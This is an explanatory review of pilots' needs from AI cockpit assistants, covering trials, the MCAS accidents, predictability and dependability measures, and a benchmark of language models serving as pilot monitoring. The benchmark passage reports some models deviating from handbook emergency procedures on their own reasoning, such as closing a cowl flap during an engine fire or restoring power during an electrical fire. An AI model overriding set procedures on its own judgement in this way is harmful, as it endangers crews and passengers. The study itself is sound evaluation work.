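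Fourteen pilots with a current or past A320 qualification worked through two exercises in video calls. They could not operate the prototype directly because they did not have the software. In the first exercise, a jammed rudder on a flight from Stockholm to Rome limited the crosswind for landing to 15 knots on a windy day. In the second, a hydraulic failure between Marseille and Stavanger left the crew able to lower the landing gear but not raise it again. An abandoned landing would then use much more fuel, so the choice of airport would largely commit the crew to one region.

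The pilots rated most features favourably. The weakest was a view that used coloured bars to compare airports. Most of the pilots found it complex and thought it would take practice. Thirteen of the 14 said that the filters did not cover their airline's needs. They suggested adding filters for maintenance, medical care, ground handling and a second independent runway in case the first closed. Twelve wanted to see the planned route on the map, and ten wanted labels on the airports.

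The labels are an ordinary usability issue, but the missing airline information affects the advice itself. Without it, the tool could calculate every distance and crosswind correctly and still recommend an airport where nobody can repair the aircraft. This illustrates the worry about complexity that Zhang and colleagues heard in their interviews.

In the exercises, the pilots had plenty of time to decide and did not have to fly an aircraft. Paul and colleagues did not measure how quickly or how well the pilots decided, so the ratings show what the pilots liked about the tool, not whether it improved their decisions.

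### When fighter pilots relied on a route planner

In a French study, *Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, Donnot, Hauret and colleagues (2022) inferred pilots' trust from what they did. Four military pilots flew a simulated bombing mission in a Mirage 2000 fighter. An AI system called PathOptim offered three kinds of route through enemy air defences. Green routes avoided missile zones as far as possible, red ones were fastest, and amber ones were a compromise. When the threats changed, the pilot had to refresh the system, choose a route and follow it.

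The researchers replayed each flight and compared the pilot's actions with what PathOptim could usefully do. They recorded under-trust if the system could help and the pilot ignored it. They recorded over-trust if the pilot needed to refresh it and did not, or consulted it about soldiers with rocket launchers, which it could not detect. The pilots knew the system's limitations in advance.

All four pilots bombed the target and survived. They followed the suggested routes for 62% to 73% of the flying time, but the share of events showing appropriate trust ranged from 33% to 82% across pilots. Each pilot had only six to 13 events, so these shares are unstable. The method also counts ignoring a helpful route as under-trust, even if the pilot had a sensible reason. Still, the result suggests that telling pilots about a system's limits does not ensure that they use it appropriately.

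From these episodes, Donnot and colleagues drew five design principles, which form the acronym in their title:

- Guidance: give the pilot the information needed to carry out the advice, such as a warning of a tight diving turn.
- Recommendation and realism: point out poor use of the system, and take account of the real surroundings, such as a valley that offers cover.
- Error margin: state how far the pilot can depart from the advice before it stops being valid.
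- Automation: update the advice automatically when the situation changes.
- Transition: make proposals clear enough that the pilot can decide quickly.

The principle on error margins would also suit an airliner. For example, a diversion assistant could tell the crew that an airport remains within reach only if they turn within the next five minutes. Automatic updates would remove one cause of over-trust, because pilots could no longer forget to refresh the route. Pilots would still decide whether to follow it.

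### What pilots prefer and what helps them

Pilots may not notice what improves their performance. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a virtual-reality mission while judging statements about a target's position, presented as proposals from AI-enabled drones. Half the statements were wrong. Eighteen participants then practiced this task for 45 minutes, and everyone flew again the next day.

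The trained group's error rate fell from 48% to 25%, while the untrained group's fell from 51% to 43%. The trained group's average response time also fell more, from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds. Both groups reported a similar drop in workload, so a designer who relied on those ratings would have missed the benefit of the training.

Pilots ask for explanations in interviews, and in feedback on a rerouting version of HARVIS they wanted more insight into its suggestions, according to Paul and colleagues. But when Ternus (2024) tested an airport-advice interface with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator, adding explanatory details did not significantly change how trustworthy they found it. The interface scored 75.49 on the System Usability Scale, which is above average. With so few pilots, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and trustworthiness ratings do not measure whether explanations helped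 pilots detect bad advice.

Pilots can also underestimate existing problems. The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed reported no difficulty in monitoring today's automation, and the question irritated some of them, but decades of research have found that people become complacent when they monitor reliable systems. Pilots know the demands of their work better than designers do, but finding out whether a feature helps them requires a separate test.

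### Airline, military and private pilots

Airline and military pilots both want the final say, though their reasons differ somewhat. All ten pilots in the interviews by Dieter and colleagues stressed responsibility, and some objected to answering for an AI system's errors. One test pilot in the 2021 study objected to a design that would stop an aircraft from entering a forbidden area, because the mission might be inside it, and wanted an alert instead.

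The information pilots need also differs with the type of flying. Airline pilots asked DLR for information on maintenance and ground handling, whereas the fighter study dealt with terrain, threats and arriving on time. Experience may matter as much as the type of flying. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), experienced Black Hawk helicopter pilots considered adaptive guidance useful for training novices but unnecessary for themselves in routine operations.

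Private pilots are largely missing from this evidence. In *Quantifying the Safety Benefits of a Digital Copilot in General Aviation*, Burns, Bonaceto and colleagues estimated that an assistant for solo pilots could significantly reduce accidents, but they modelled workload and errors rather than asking pilots what they wanted. A pilot flying alone has no colleague to catch a wrong suggestion and may have less training on the equipment. Dependability and learnability could therefore matter even more to private pilots than to airline crews, but nobody has asked both groups the same questions.

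### A tentative order of priorities

Control comes first on the present evidence, because it has the highest rating in the largest pilot survey and recurs in the interviews and the associations' position. Dependability in complex situations is a close second. It might come first if pilots were asked to rate its importance, since Miller and colleagues measured only how much confidence pilots have in AI. Learnability and transparency follow, and the four-point difference between training and understanding AI decisions is too small to rank one above the other. Ease of use comes next.

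Pilots rarely ask for predictability by name, but their descriptions of monitoring depend on it. One pilot told Zhang and colleagues that the exact hydraulic pressure did not matter as long as the display showed it in the green range. Another described checking that each checklist step produced the expected reaction. An assistant's advice often has no such range or expected reaction, which makes it harder to notice when something is wrong.

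Pilots appear to consider adaptation to their state a low priority, and some forms of it are unwelcome. In EASA's survey, trust in a system that monitors a pilot's physiological data averaged only 3.86 out of 7.

The table lists the properties in this tentative order, with the two hardest to rank at the end. A dash means the studies discussed here provide no direct evidence.

| Property | Interviews | Surveys | Trials | Pilots' associations |
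|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Final say for the pilot (Zhang and colleagues) | 93% want to override AI and stay engaged (Miller and colleagues) | – | Pilot chooses and starts every action |
| Dependability | Main worry is complex situations (Zhang and colleagues) | Condition for smaller crews (Kranich and colleagues) | 13 of 14 found airline needs missing (Paul and colleagues) | Same standards as other aircraft systems |
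| Learnability | Understand the system before use (Dieter and colleagues) | 83% value specific training (Miller and colleagues) | Practice cut errors in judging proposals (Hurault and colleagues) | Training on AI and its limits |
| Transparency | Reasons for unexpected advice (Zhang and colleagues) | 79% want to understand decisions (Miller and colleagues) | Extra detail had no clear effect on trust (Ternus) | Show reasons and confidence |
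| Ease of use | No added workload (Dieter and colleagues) | – | Most features liked, comparison bars less so (Paul and colleagues) | Intuitive interaction |
| Predictability | Pilots check systems against expectations (Zhang and colleagues) | – | State when advice stops being valid (Donnot and colleagues) | Concern about failures without warning |
| Adaptation to the pilot's state | – | Low trust in physiological monitoring (Berlenga) | Seen as useful mainly for novices (*AdaptiveCoPilot*) | Monitoring only if voluntary and for safety |

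## Predicting what the assistant will do next

Pilots predict a machine's behaviour from a mental model, their working idea of what the machine responds to and how. A pilot who lowers the landing gear expects extra drag and a set of green lights, and notices if one light stays dark. The model can be technically crude as long as the pilot can use it to predict what will happen next in time to act.

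Some machines are much harder to model than others. *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft* (Javaux, Masson and De Keyser, 1994) sorts cockpit automation into three kinds. A function, such as the switch for the seat-belt sign, makes a single change. A functional pattern, such as retracting the landing gear, runs through a sequence that depends only on the starting conditions. An agent runs through a sequence that events along the way can alter, so the pilot has to know the rules and keep track of the conditions. Flight management systems, which can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing, are agents in this sense, and so are most of the AI assistants described so far.

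In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet, and the autopilot held one wing down to compensate. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he regained control only at 9,500 feet. The official investigators attributed the accident to the captain's failure to monitor the instruments, although they noted that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Javaux and colleagues mainly blame the design, because the automation acted independently without adequate feedback. Both explanations can be true, but the second is more useful to designers because they can improve the feedback.

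### Modes and automation surprises

A mode is a setting that changes what a control does or what a display means. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken in another. Sarter and Woods (1993) argue in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that the concept of mode error, which came from research on devices such as word processors, is too narrow for aircraft. Cockpit automation can change modes without a pilot's command, so pilots also need mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

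Sarter and Woods illustrate this with the crash of an airliner short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had entered a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the automation holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose. Pilots could activate this mode in three ways. The least obvious was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did this without realising how close the aircraft was to that altitude. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late for the engines to recover from idle.

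To find out how well pilots could anticipate such behaviour, Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator for an hour. Fourteen had flown the type on the line and six were finishing their training on it. Most of them handled routine tasks well, but unusual situations exposed gaps:

- Before take-off, the researchers asked how the pilots would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step.
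- Five pilots foresaw both of the main mode indications for the take-off run, and only one could predict the whole sequence.
- Only three could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals. Seven could not name any.
- When the signal that guides the descent failed, the display showed this by removing symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

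Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experienced pilots can go for years without discovering a gap in their knowledge, because they stick to a few familiar methods and the awkward situations seldom arise. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said afterwards. Others could describe the automatic throttle correctly in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge when they needed it, so a written test would have missed the problem.

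*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) defines an automation surprise as when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Pilots describe it with questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the pilot's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do, all at the same time. Crews usually notice the mismatch from the aircraft's movements rather than the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they may have little time to respond.

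An AI assistant can easily meet all three conditions. The diversion assistant that shortens its list of airports under high workload has at least two modes, even if its designers don't call them that, and it switches between them by itself. If it is a learned model, instructors may also lack a complete list of what triggers a switch.

### MCAS step by step

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was behind the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, used no AI. It followed fixed rules, and an engineer could have predicted each of its actions from the software, but the pilots could not. This makes MCAS a useful test of what predictability means.

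The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) that MCAS was part of the speed trim system and improved the aircraft's pitch handling at certain speeds and angles of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and the wing stalls if it is too large. Trim is an adjustment at the tail that holds the nose up or down without constant force on the controls.

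On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The cycle that followed went like this:

1. The sensor falsely indicated a high angle of attack. MCAS took its data from this sensor alone.
2. MCAS trimmed the nose down.
3. The pilots trimmed it back up.
4. The software treated the pilots' correction as a signal to reset. The false reading was still there, so MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

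According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the reset should have depended on the angle of attack falling below its threshold, and the cycle ran 24 times before the pilots lost control. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’*.

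All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions were present. MCAS acted without an instruction, its feedback was poor, and the pilots' mental model did not include it at all because Boeing had not told them about it. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, calls the system "undisclosed". Each correction by the pilots would have seemed to work until the nose went down again, and without knowing the reset rule they could not tell that their own correction was allowing the next command.

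Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond to uncommanded movements immediately and correctly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) challenged this in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The faulty sensor data also set off several alerts, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Aerospace America quotes the board's finding that the movements and alerts together did not prompt the crews to carry out the right procedure at once.

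Boeing's redesign of MCAS made the system's behaviour easier to predict. MCAS now operates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and an FAA official testified that a difference of 5.5 degrees or more disables it (Shepardson, 2019). Boeing also limited it to one activation in response to erroneous data and ensured that pilots can always overcome its command with the control column. Manuals and training now cover MCAS, and pilots have less to remember about it.

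Poor predictability was one of several causes of the crash. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). The aircraft had shown similar symptoms on its previous flight, but nobody fixed the fault because the defect log entry was incomplete.

### Feeling able to predict and predicting correctly

Researchers can measure perceived predictability by asking pilots how predictable an assistant seems. To measure objective predictability, they can ask pilots to make specific forecasts and check them against what the assistant does.

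Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a fuller measure of perceived predictability than the single item in the User Experience Questionnaire. They cut an initial 60 statements to six with the help of experts, interviews and statistical tests. Users rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the score is the average rating. The statements cover three facets. The table paraphrases them and gives the ratings from the researchers' scoring example.

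| Facet | Statements | Example ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective: can I predict it overall? | The system behaves predictably; I can tell which responses are likely | 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| Epistemic: have I seen enough of it? | I have observed enough responses; past responses tell me what to expect | 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| Aleatory: is it consistent? | I can tell the reasons for its decisions; its behaviour has a consistent pattern | 6, 5 | 5.5 |

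The overall score here is 4.3. A pilot who answered like this would consider the assistant consistent but want more practice with it. The opposite pattern would indicate a design fault that practice cannot fix. However, the three facets correlated at about 0.9 in the first study, so people barely distinguished between them. Schuff and colleagues therefore consider a single overall score justified.

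In that study, 200 people saw examples of an invented system sorting coloured shapes into class A or class B. They then predicted the class of three new shapes and filled in the questionnaire. The number and consistency of the examples varied between groups. Scores were about two points higher for the most predictable version than for the most random one, which suggests that the scale measures what it should.

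The second study, also with 200 people, used a real but simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It made systematic mistakes, such as rating "Not bad!" as negative. Each participant studied 20 classified reviews and then predicted how the program would classify new ones. Some saw explanations, either as a heat map that highlighted the important words or a bar chart of the same values. For two other groups, the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

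The results for feeling and accuracy came apart:

| Change to the system | Perceived predictability | Accuracy of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps instead of bar charts | Higher | No significant change |
| Random noise | No significant change | Lower |

Explanations had a small effect, about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, and the difference was mainly between the two formats. The effect also depended on whether participants had tried out sentences of their own. Before adjusting for other factors, the correlation between perceived predictability and accuracy was only 0.05. After the researchers controlled for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program forecast its behavior somewhat better, so the questionnaire is still somewhat informative. Higher trust was associated with worse forecasts.

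People noticed randomness with the shapes but missed it with the reviews. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants in the second study relied on their own reading of each review and mistook this for an understanding of the program. The program misclassified half of the new reviews, so a participant who judged each one correctly would have predicted only 10 of the 20 results. The first task offered no such shortcut, because people have no prior opinion about whether an orange triangle belongs in class A.

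Pilots have strong, well-founded opinions about which airport to choose or when to abandon a landing. As long as the assistant agrees with them, they may feel that they understand it, when they have only learned that it usually reaches the same answer. Their lack of understanding would show when it reaches a different one. A manufacturer that relied on pilots' ratings could also improve them by changing how an explanation looks, without helping pilots predict what the assistant will do.

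These results come from lay people recruited online, who spent a short time with a word-counting program and lost nothing if they guessed wrong. Airline pilots train on their equipment, use it for years and have procedures that describe what to expect, all of which could bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. We can therefore infer little about cockpits from the size of the effects. The mismatch itself is harder to dismiss, because Sarter and Woods found signs of the same overconfidence among professional pilots using a system they flew with at work.

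### A high rating and 24 correct forecasts

Suppose ten pilots try the diversion assistant in a simulator. Four times during each flight, the instructor pauses the simulation just before the assistant responds and asks the pilot to predict whether it will list three airports, show one, advise continuing to the destination, or give no advice. Afterwards the pilots give the assistant an average score of 6.1 out of 7 on the predictability questionnaire.

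Of their 40 forecasts, 24 are correct:

Objective predictability = 24 ÷ 40 = 60%

With only 40 forecasts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 74%. The real uncertainty is greater because each pilot gave four answers, which are not independent. Even at the top of that range, the assistant would surprise pilots about one time in four.

The result looks worse when compared with a simple guess. In this invented trial, the assistant listed three airports in 22 of the 40 cases, so someone who had never seen it and always predicted three would have scored 55%.

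| Situation | Forecasts | Correct forecasts by pilots | Correct if the answer is always "three airports" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm cruise | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| High workload | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 22 |

The pilots have learned how the assistant behaves in calm conditions but almost nothing about how it behaves under pressure. Their high rating may accurately describe the behaviour they know. To fill the gap, the researchers should show them the change of mode, let them practise it, then repeat the forecasts. They should also record which mistakes the pilots made, because failing to expect an engine shutdown could be fatal, while expecting three airports and getting one is a nuisance.

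### A checklist that runs by itself

Researchers at Cranfield University, working with Rolls-Royce, tested an assistant that could shut down an engine (Saunders, Blundell and colleagues, 2026, *Principles for ‘intelligent assistant’ systems in future flight deck design*). They asked four pilots to fly a simulated Airbus A330 alone, as if the other pilot were incapacitated. Two were military pilots, one was a commercial and test pilot, and one was a private pilot. The four averaged 5,475 flying hours.

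In each scenario the left engine's oil overheated during the cruise near London, and the assistant began the shutdown checklist in place of the missing pilot monitoring. It waited 5 to 10 seconds before each action so that the pilot could check the action and step in. The researchers based this timing on estimates from the pilots. The display showed finished items in green, unfinished ones in amber and the current one in white with a countdown.

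The study compared three kinds of cue: the colours and countdown on the display, a recorded voice that announced each action and the time remaining, and throttle levers that moved by themselves. In half the scenarios, the pilot sat at the controls and had to perform some critical steps. In the others, the assistant completed the whole checklist while the pilot was out of the seat, and the pilot could later call up a timed list of its actions. Two pilots flew six scenarios with one kind of cue at a time. The other two flew eight, including two that combined the cues. The researchers interviewed all four pilots after the scenarios.

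The pilots struggled to keep up with the assistant, even though it followed a known checklist in a fixed order and displayed a countdown to its next action.

Pilots complained most often about the assistant's pace. "This checklist is moving on regardless," one pilot said. The pilots wanted to deal with other things first, because the aircraft could not hold altitude on one engine and they had to arrange a descent with air traffic control. The assistant also did not set the remaining engine to maximum continuous thrust before the shutdown, so the aircraft began to drift down. Longer delays would not necessarily help, because, as another pilot pointed out, a countdown draws the eye "to the expense of almost everything else".

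The second problem was the handover. When the assistant reached a step it could not perform, it left the pilot with a partly completed checklist. The display showed the next step but not who would perform it. One pilot described "picking up half a drill" without knowing when to step in. Another watched the countdown reach zero and realised that the step was the pilot's job only when nothing happened.

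The pilots also missed having a person cross-check before a critical switch moves. One participant said, "no one is cross checking". Another worried that the assistant might shut down the wrong engine, the error that brought down the TransAsia flight. The pilots could stop the assistant only by turning it off completely.

The pilots disliked spoken narration of every step, mainly because it could drown out the radio, and preferred chimes or speech reserved for important events. One pilot, though, liked having a voice and only wanted to be able to silence it, and the researchers report that speech helped pilots follow what the system was doing. They tentatively favour visual cues combined with moving throttles, but acknowledge that the study did not establish the best combination.

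The pilots' background in a different kind of flying may have affected what they expected the assistant to do. Saunders and colleagues note that timed actions are more common in military flying, whereas commercial and private pilots learn to diagnose a problem before they respond. An assistant that starts a countdown immediately conflicts with that training, even if every step is correct.

The study used four pilots, a rough prototype and a scenario that the participants found unrealistic, so it cannot show how common these problems would be. The researchers collected opinions and did not ask the pilots to predict what the assistant would do, so it is also unclear how often it surprised them. The interviews do provide a list of things to fix. The pilots suggested a button to start the automatic actions when they were ready, and the researchers propose that critical switches require one movement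 from the system and another from the pilot. The assistant's timing was based on the pilots' own estimates, which seemed reasonable until they had to fly with them.

### Turning predictability into a rule

A specific requirement about what the assistant will never do, or will do only under certain conditions, can be verified, unlike "The assistant shall be predictable." It is also easier for a pilot to remember.

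Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, did this for an assistant on short city flights. Their simulated aircraft works out its position from GPS, a laser sensor (lidar) and an inertial unit that measures its own motion. Tall buildings can disturb GPS, so the assistant compares the three and considers a sensor reliable if it roughly agrees with at least one other. If the sensor in use fails this test, the assistant alerts the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. The rule for what happens next is:

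- If the pilot agrees that the current sensor is unreliable and another reliable one is available, the aircraft switches to the recommended sensor.
- In every other case, it keeps the current one.

The sensor must therefore not change if the pilot disagrees. The researchers proved this in two stages, using software that checks every sequence of events a model allows, whereas a simulator trial covers only a sample.

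They first built a model of the whole team, with separate obligations for the pilot and the assistant, and proved that this rule and eight other properties always hold if both meet their obligations. They then translated the assistant's program into a form that a second tool could analyse, and confirmed that the program does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees.

Formal analysis and simulation together uncovered nine errors, including some in the behaviour the rule describes. The assistant's program had no response to the pilot's answer because separate software handled that answer. The program also recommended switching to a replacement sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable. A pilot might have flown many times without encountering either fault.

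The proof assumes that the pilot answers every alert, and the researchers left late or missing answers to future work. The property they checked in the second stage matches the original rule in intent but not exactly. Their assistant follows explicit rules and does not learn. A learned model would be much harder to analyse in this way, though a designer could let it recommend a sensor and leave the switching to a small rule-based program.

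Even when the rule holds, a pilot who wrongly trusts the GPS will keep flying on it. The aircraft may then be in the wrong place, although the assistant is entirely predictable.

Similar rules could address the other cases. The ones below are illustrations, and engineers would have to check each for side effects.

| System | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| MCAS | After the pilot counters a nose-down command, the system does not repeat it until the angle-of-attack reading has returned to normal |
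| Cranfield's checklist | No engine switch moves until the pilot has confirmed which engine |
| Cranfield's checklist | Every step shows whether the pilot or the assistant will carry it out |
| Diversion assistant | The list is never shortened without a visible label that says so |

A proof can show that the machine obeys such a rule, but pilots also have to know the rule and remember it under pressure. To test this, an instructor could pause the simulator just after a pilot rejects the assistant's warning and ask the pilot to predict which sensor the aircraft will use next.

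## Dependability and how far pilots should rely on the assistant

A pilot who can predict what an assistant will do still needs to know how often it will be right. Engineers treat this as a question of dependability, which covers several properties. The four below matter most in a cockpit.

| Property | Engineering meaning | How a failure might look to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The probability that the system works without failing for a given time under stated conditions | The assistant misses an engine fault |
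| Availability | The share of time that the system is ready for use | The assistant is restarting when weather closes the destination |
| Safety | Freedom from unacceptable risk of harm | The assistant recommends shutting down the healthy engine |
| Integrity | Freedom from improper changes to the system or its data; in navigation, also the assurance that information is correct and that users get a warning when it is not | The assistant uses an old runway length and gives no warning |

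For equipment that breaks at random, engineers can calculate some of these directly. Suppose the assistant's computer fails once every 1,000 hours on average and takes 10 hours to repair:

Reliability over a two-hour flight = e^(−2 ÷ 1,000) = 99.8%

Availability = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 10) = 99.0%

A learned model can also fail while the computer is working correctly, because its training examples covered the situation poorly. Its error rate therefore depends on where and when pilots use it. A rate measured on summer flights in Spain may not hold for winter flights in Norway, so the rate means little unless engineers state the operational domain, which is the set of conditions under which they have shown that the assistant works.

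Improving one aspect of dependability can make another worse. An assistant that switches itself off whenever its sensors disagree is safer but less available. A system can also do what its designers specified and still be unsafe, as MCAS was when it acted on a single faulty sensor.

Pilots rarely see these figures, so they have to judge an assistant from a handful of events, such as a missed fault, a false alarm or different answers to the same question on two flights.

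### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a dangerous fault occurs on 1 flight in 10,000. An assistant detects it 99% of the time, and gives a false alarm on 1% of the flights without it. Over a million flights:

- The fault occurs on 100 flights. The assistant detects 99 of these faults and misses one.
- The other 999,900 flights have no fault, but the assistant gives a false alarm on 9,999 of them.

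Share of alerts that are true = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

Only about 1 alert in 100 is true. A pilot who makes 500 flights a year would get about five false alarms a year and one true alert every 20 years. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise the assistant as 99% accurate, since it gives the right result on 990,000 of the million flights. An assistant that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate by the same measure.

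Better detection hardly helps, because there are so few faults to detect. Fewer false alarms make a much bigger difference:

| Flights with a false alarm | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before alerting, but the assistant then misses more real faults. Another is to monitor for the fault only when it is more likely. If the same assistant monitored only flights with a 1 in 100 chance of the fault, half its alerts would be true, without any improvement to the detector.

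An alert that is usually false still contains information. In the example, it raises the chance of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. That justifies checking the instruments, but not shutting down an engine. But a pilot who has checked many times and found nothing may stop checking.

Human factors researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alert sounds) from reliance in a narrow sense (assuming that all is well when no alert sounds). False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and missed events mainly weaken reliance. The pilot in the example has probably never experienced a missed fault, and so could easily come to ignore the alerts but still assume that all is well without one.

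### Trust, reliance and a second opinion

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone or something else, such as a technology. Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance, in its broader sense, is what the pilot does, and the two can differ. A pilot with no time to check may follow an assistant without trusting it, and one who trusts it may still check because the procedure requires it.

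Trust is calibrated when it matches how dependable the assistant is in the situation at hand. Over-reliance means accepting advice that the pilot should have checked or rejected. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that would have helped. In their fighter study, Donnot and colleagues split under-trust into "defiance", when a pilot refreshed the route planner but did not follow its routes, and "distrust", when the pilot neither refreshed the planner nor followed its routes. The distinction helps designers because a pilot who looked at a route and rejected it may have had a good reason, which the designers can ask about.

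Over-reliance on ordinary autopilots is already a concern. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a US general aviation safety committee's warning that relying too much on the autopilot, along with declining hand-flying skills, can contribute to fatal controlled flight into terrain. In these accidents, a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

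A simple calculation shows what over-reliance can cost a team. Suppose an assistant gives the right answer 90% of the time, and the pilot alone would be right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the pilot is no more likely to be wrong when the assistant is wrong. The pilot accepts 95% of the correct advice, and falls back on his or her own answer after rejecting any advice. If *a* is the share of wrong advice that the pilot accepts, then:

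Team error = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2) + 0.1 × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.2] = 2.9% + (8% × *a*)

The first part covers cases where the pilot rejects correct advice and then makes a mistake. The second covers cases where the advice is wrong and the pilot either accepts it or replaces it with an answer that may also be wrong.

| How the pilot uses the assistant | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Team error |
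|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Always follows it | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Catches some of its errors | 95% | 60% | 7.7% |
| Accepts nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 10.5% |
| Rejects too much | 50% | 10% | 11.8% |

The pilot who accepts 95% of all advice cannot tell good advice from bad, so the rejected 5% is effectively a random sample. The team does slightly worse than the assistant alone because the pilot replaces that 5% with answers that are less accurate on average. If the pilot accepts 95% of correct advice, the team beats the assistant only when the pilot accepts less than about 89% of wrong advice. The last row shows that under-reliance can reduce accuracy even more, although that pilot catches nearly all the errors.

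The assumption that the errors are independent also matters. Suppose instead that the pilot is still right 80% of the time overall but is wrong whenever the assistant is, perhaps because both depend on the same faulty sensor. The team's error rate is then 10.5% no matter how much wrong advice the pilot rejects, because the pilot's own answer is also wrong in those cases. A human check needs a separate source of information to be useful.

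### Language models as the pilot monitoring

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how dependably 12 language models could carry out emergency procedures. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring in a simulated light aircraft, either a single-engine Cessna 172S or a twin-engine Piper Seminole. A captain flew the aircraft and gave an opening instruction, then left the model to read instruments and operate switches through software commands. The 73 tasks included engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that would not extend.

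The main measure is "safety-gated" success, which means that a model leaves the aircraft in the required final state and breaks none of the task's safety rules along the way. Both the final state and the rules come from the aircraft's handbook. During an electrical fire, for example, the model must not open the cabin vents until the fire is out. If it opens them early, the run fails even if it closes them again, and the model gets no message that it has broken a rule. The model also can't declare the fire out itself, because the simulator extinguishes the fire only after the model has taken the necessary steps.

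Each model attempted every task three times. The table shows the top four models and the lowest-scoring one.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks passed all three times | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

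Across all models, 67% of the failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as stopping the fire, but left something else undone. Another 32% missed a critical goal, and only about 1% finished the whole task but broke a safety rule. The high figures in the last column need careful reading, because a model that does very little breaks few rules. A pilot might miss one switch in the wrong position more easily than an obvious mistake.

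The models were inconsistent too. In 31% of model-task pairs, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. GPT-5.6-sol missed few steps, but it carried out 88% of the steps it missed on another attempt at the same task. A pilot who had watched it complete a procedure perfectly could not assume it would do so again.

Other failures were more systematic. Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs from four models that displayed their reasoning. In 39% of them, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. During an engine fire in the Piper, three of the four models closed the cowl flap, a cooling vent on the engine cover, to starve the fire of oxygen, although the handbook procedure is to open it. In a Cessna electrical fire, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery connected, so the fire warning stayed on. Reasoning that the light might only need a reset, the model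 opened the vents and restored the power.

Stronger models improved less on the kinds of emergency where several models shared the same mistaken reasons. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded on 40% of its attempts at these tasks, compared with 80% on a control group of tasks that weaker models had found equally hard. The reasons sound plausible to anyone with general knowledge, so they could be especially dangerous in a crew. A pilot who also believes that closing a vent starves a fire would probably accept the assistant's advice, so the pilot's error would not be independent of the assistant's.

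Aviation knowledge was not enough for a model to perform well in the cockpit. Six of the models also took a test of 1,200 multiple-choice questions and scored between 74% and 89%, but their success rates in the cockpit ranged from 12% to 59%. Two models with similar test scores had cockpit success rates that differed by more than a factor of two.

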